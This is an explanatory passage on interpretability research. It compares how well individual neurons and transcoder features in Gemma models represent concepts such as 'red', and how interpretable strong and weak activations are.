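The neurons still carry the information. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, a probe using eight neurons scored 0.991, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while a probe using eight transcoder features scored 0.996. With only one unit, the neuron probe scored 0.891 and the feature probe 0.988. No single neuron is dedicated to "social security", but a few together identify it almost perfectly. This fits the earlier finding that early layers represent two-word phrases with combinations of mixed neurons.

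The best neuron's top passage never contains the pair, so something else must activate that neuron more strongly. Anyone who labelled the neuron from its strongest examples would miss its role in detecting the pair.

Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, and its 20.1% figure comes from the routed experts, which give each layer about 90,000 neurons. Superposition predicts that mixing should fall as neurons are added, so the higher figure is some evidence for superposition, though this model also differs from the other two in many other ways.

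The clearest example of neurons sharing the work comes from a prompt that asks Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". In layer 22, the model has no neuron that responds only to red. Several mixed neurons are active instead:

| Neuron | Responds to | Activation on the prompt | Weight in first "red" feature | Weight in second "red" feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7405 | Colours, and the word "color" | 8.00 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
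| 5039 | "Red", "transparent" | 5.31 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| 10102 | "Red", "ted", "teddy" | 1.40 | – | 0.21 |
| 4137 | The letter R | 0.90 | 0.09 | – |
| 10100 | "Rid", "rig", "rip" | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

Each neuron is ambiguous, but they clearly have "red" in common. Neuron 5039 could indicate that the topic is either red or transparent, and neuron 7405 indicates a colour, which points to red. The rest respond to sounds and spellings close to "red". The car detector described earlier works in much the same way.

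One of the TopK transcoders has two features whose strongest examples are all the word "red". The last two columns of the table give the mixture of neuron output vectors that best rebuilds each feature's decoder. The mixture's similarity to the first feature is 0.85, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. For the second feature, the similarities are 0.78 and 0.58. The transcoder seems to have combined into one unit what the model spreads over four neurons.

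A different transcoder for the same layer had no such unit among the important features for this prompt. It had copies of individual neurons instead, and the copy of neuron 5039 mixed "red" and "transparent" as much as the original did. This confirms that a feature can match a neuron and still be polysemantic.

The activations in this example vary almost tenfold. Ignoring every activation below 2 would keep the two neurons that contribute most to identifying the colour and drop the three that respond to sound and spelling. Whether those three matter is uncertain. Ablation linked the prediction of "red" to neurons 5039 and 7405 together, but the evidence for the weaker neurons is mainly that their output vectors help reconstruct the transcoder's features. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe the case as preliminary.

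### Strong and weak activations

To compare interpretability directly, Shabalin and Piotrowski gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten excerpts that activated one unit, ten that activated another, and an extra excerpt that activated one of the two. The model had to decide which unit the extra excerpt belonged to. Its accuracy was about the same for neurons and transcoder features when the excerpts were each unit's strongest, but noticeably lower for neurons when the excerpts came from the whole range of recorded activations.

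The test behind the first result measures whether two units can be told apart, and units can pass it without each having a single meaning. The result therefore doesn't quite show that neurons are monosemantic at the top of their activation range. For example, if ten excerpts for neuron 5039 include both "red" and "transparent", a judge can easily match another excerpt about transparency to it. When the researchers grouped the neuron's 4,096 strongest activations, they found separate clusters for red, transparency, visibility, displays and redirection, among others.

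The second result probably understates the problem with weak activations, because the test excluded the weakest ones. The recordings included a neuron only on tokens where it was among the most active in its layer. If the cut-off is the top 64, as Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend, each token contributes 0.3% of the layer's 20,480 combinations of neuron and sign. They acknowledge that they studied only strong activations and suspect, from informal checks, that weak ones may be just as interpretable or more so, but they have not tested this.

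Strong activations seem to carry much of what the model needs. The two researchers kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear map to correct the layer's output. The resulting model matched the original's predictions more closely than a model built from transcoders did, even though the transcoders reproduced the layers' outputs more accurately. However, the correction includes a constant, which could replace the steady part of the missing weak activity, as trained constants did in the skipping experiments.

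Learned features are also less specific when they activate weakly. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature were almost all about the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. A feature for transport infrastructure responded weakly to instructions about which holes to pass a mechanical part through. Templeton and colleagues suggest that a weak activation might mean that the model is less confident or that the text is only related to the concept. They also list interference between overlapping features, flaws in the dictionary, and a slightly wrong description of the feature as possible explanations.

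Removing a neuron's weak activity should do no harm, and might even help, if that activity is interference, but it discards information if the activity represents low confidence or a related idea. Templeton and colleagues found that setting very weak feature activations to zero could make features more specific without making reconstruction much worse, which suggests that a good part of the weak activity in their dictionaries was dispensable. Nobody has done the matching experiment for neurons, which would mean sampling activations below the usual cut-off, removing only those, and measuring the damage on the texts where they occurred.
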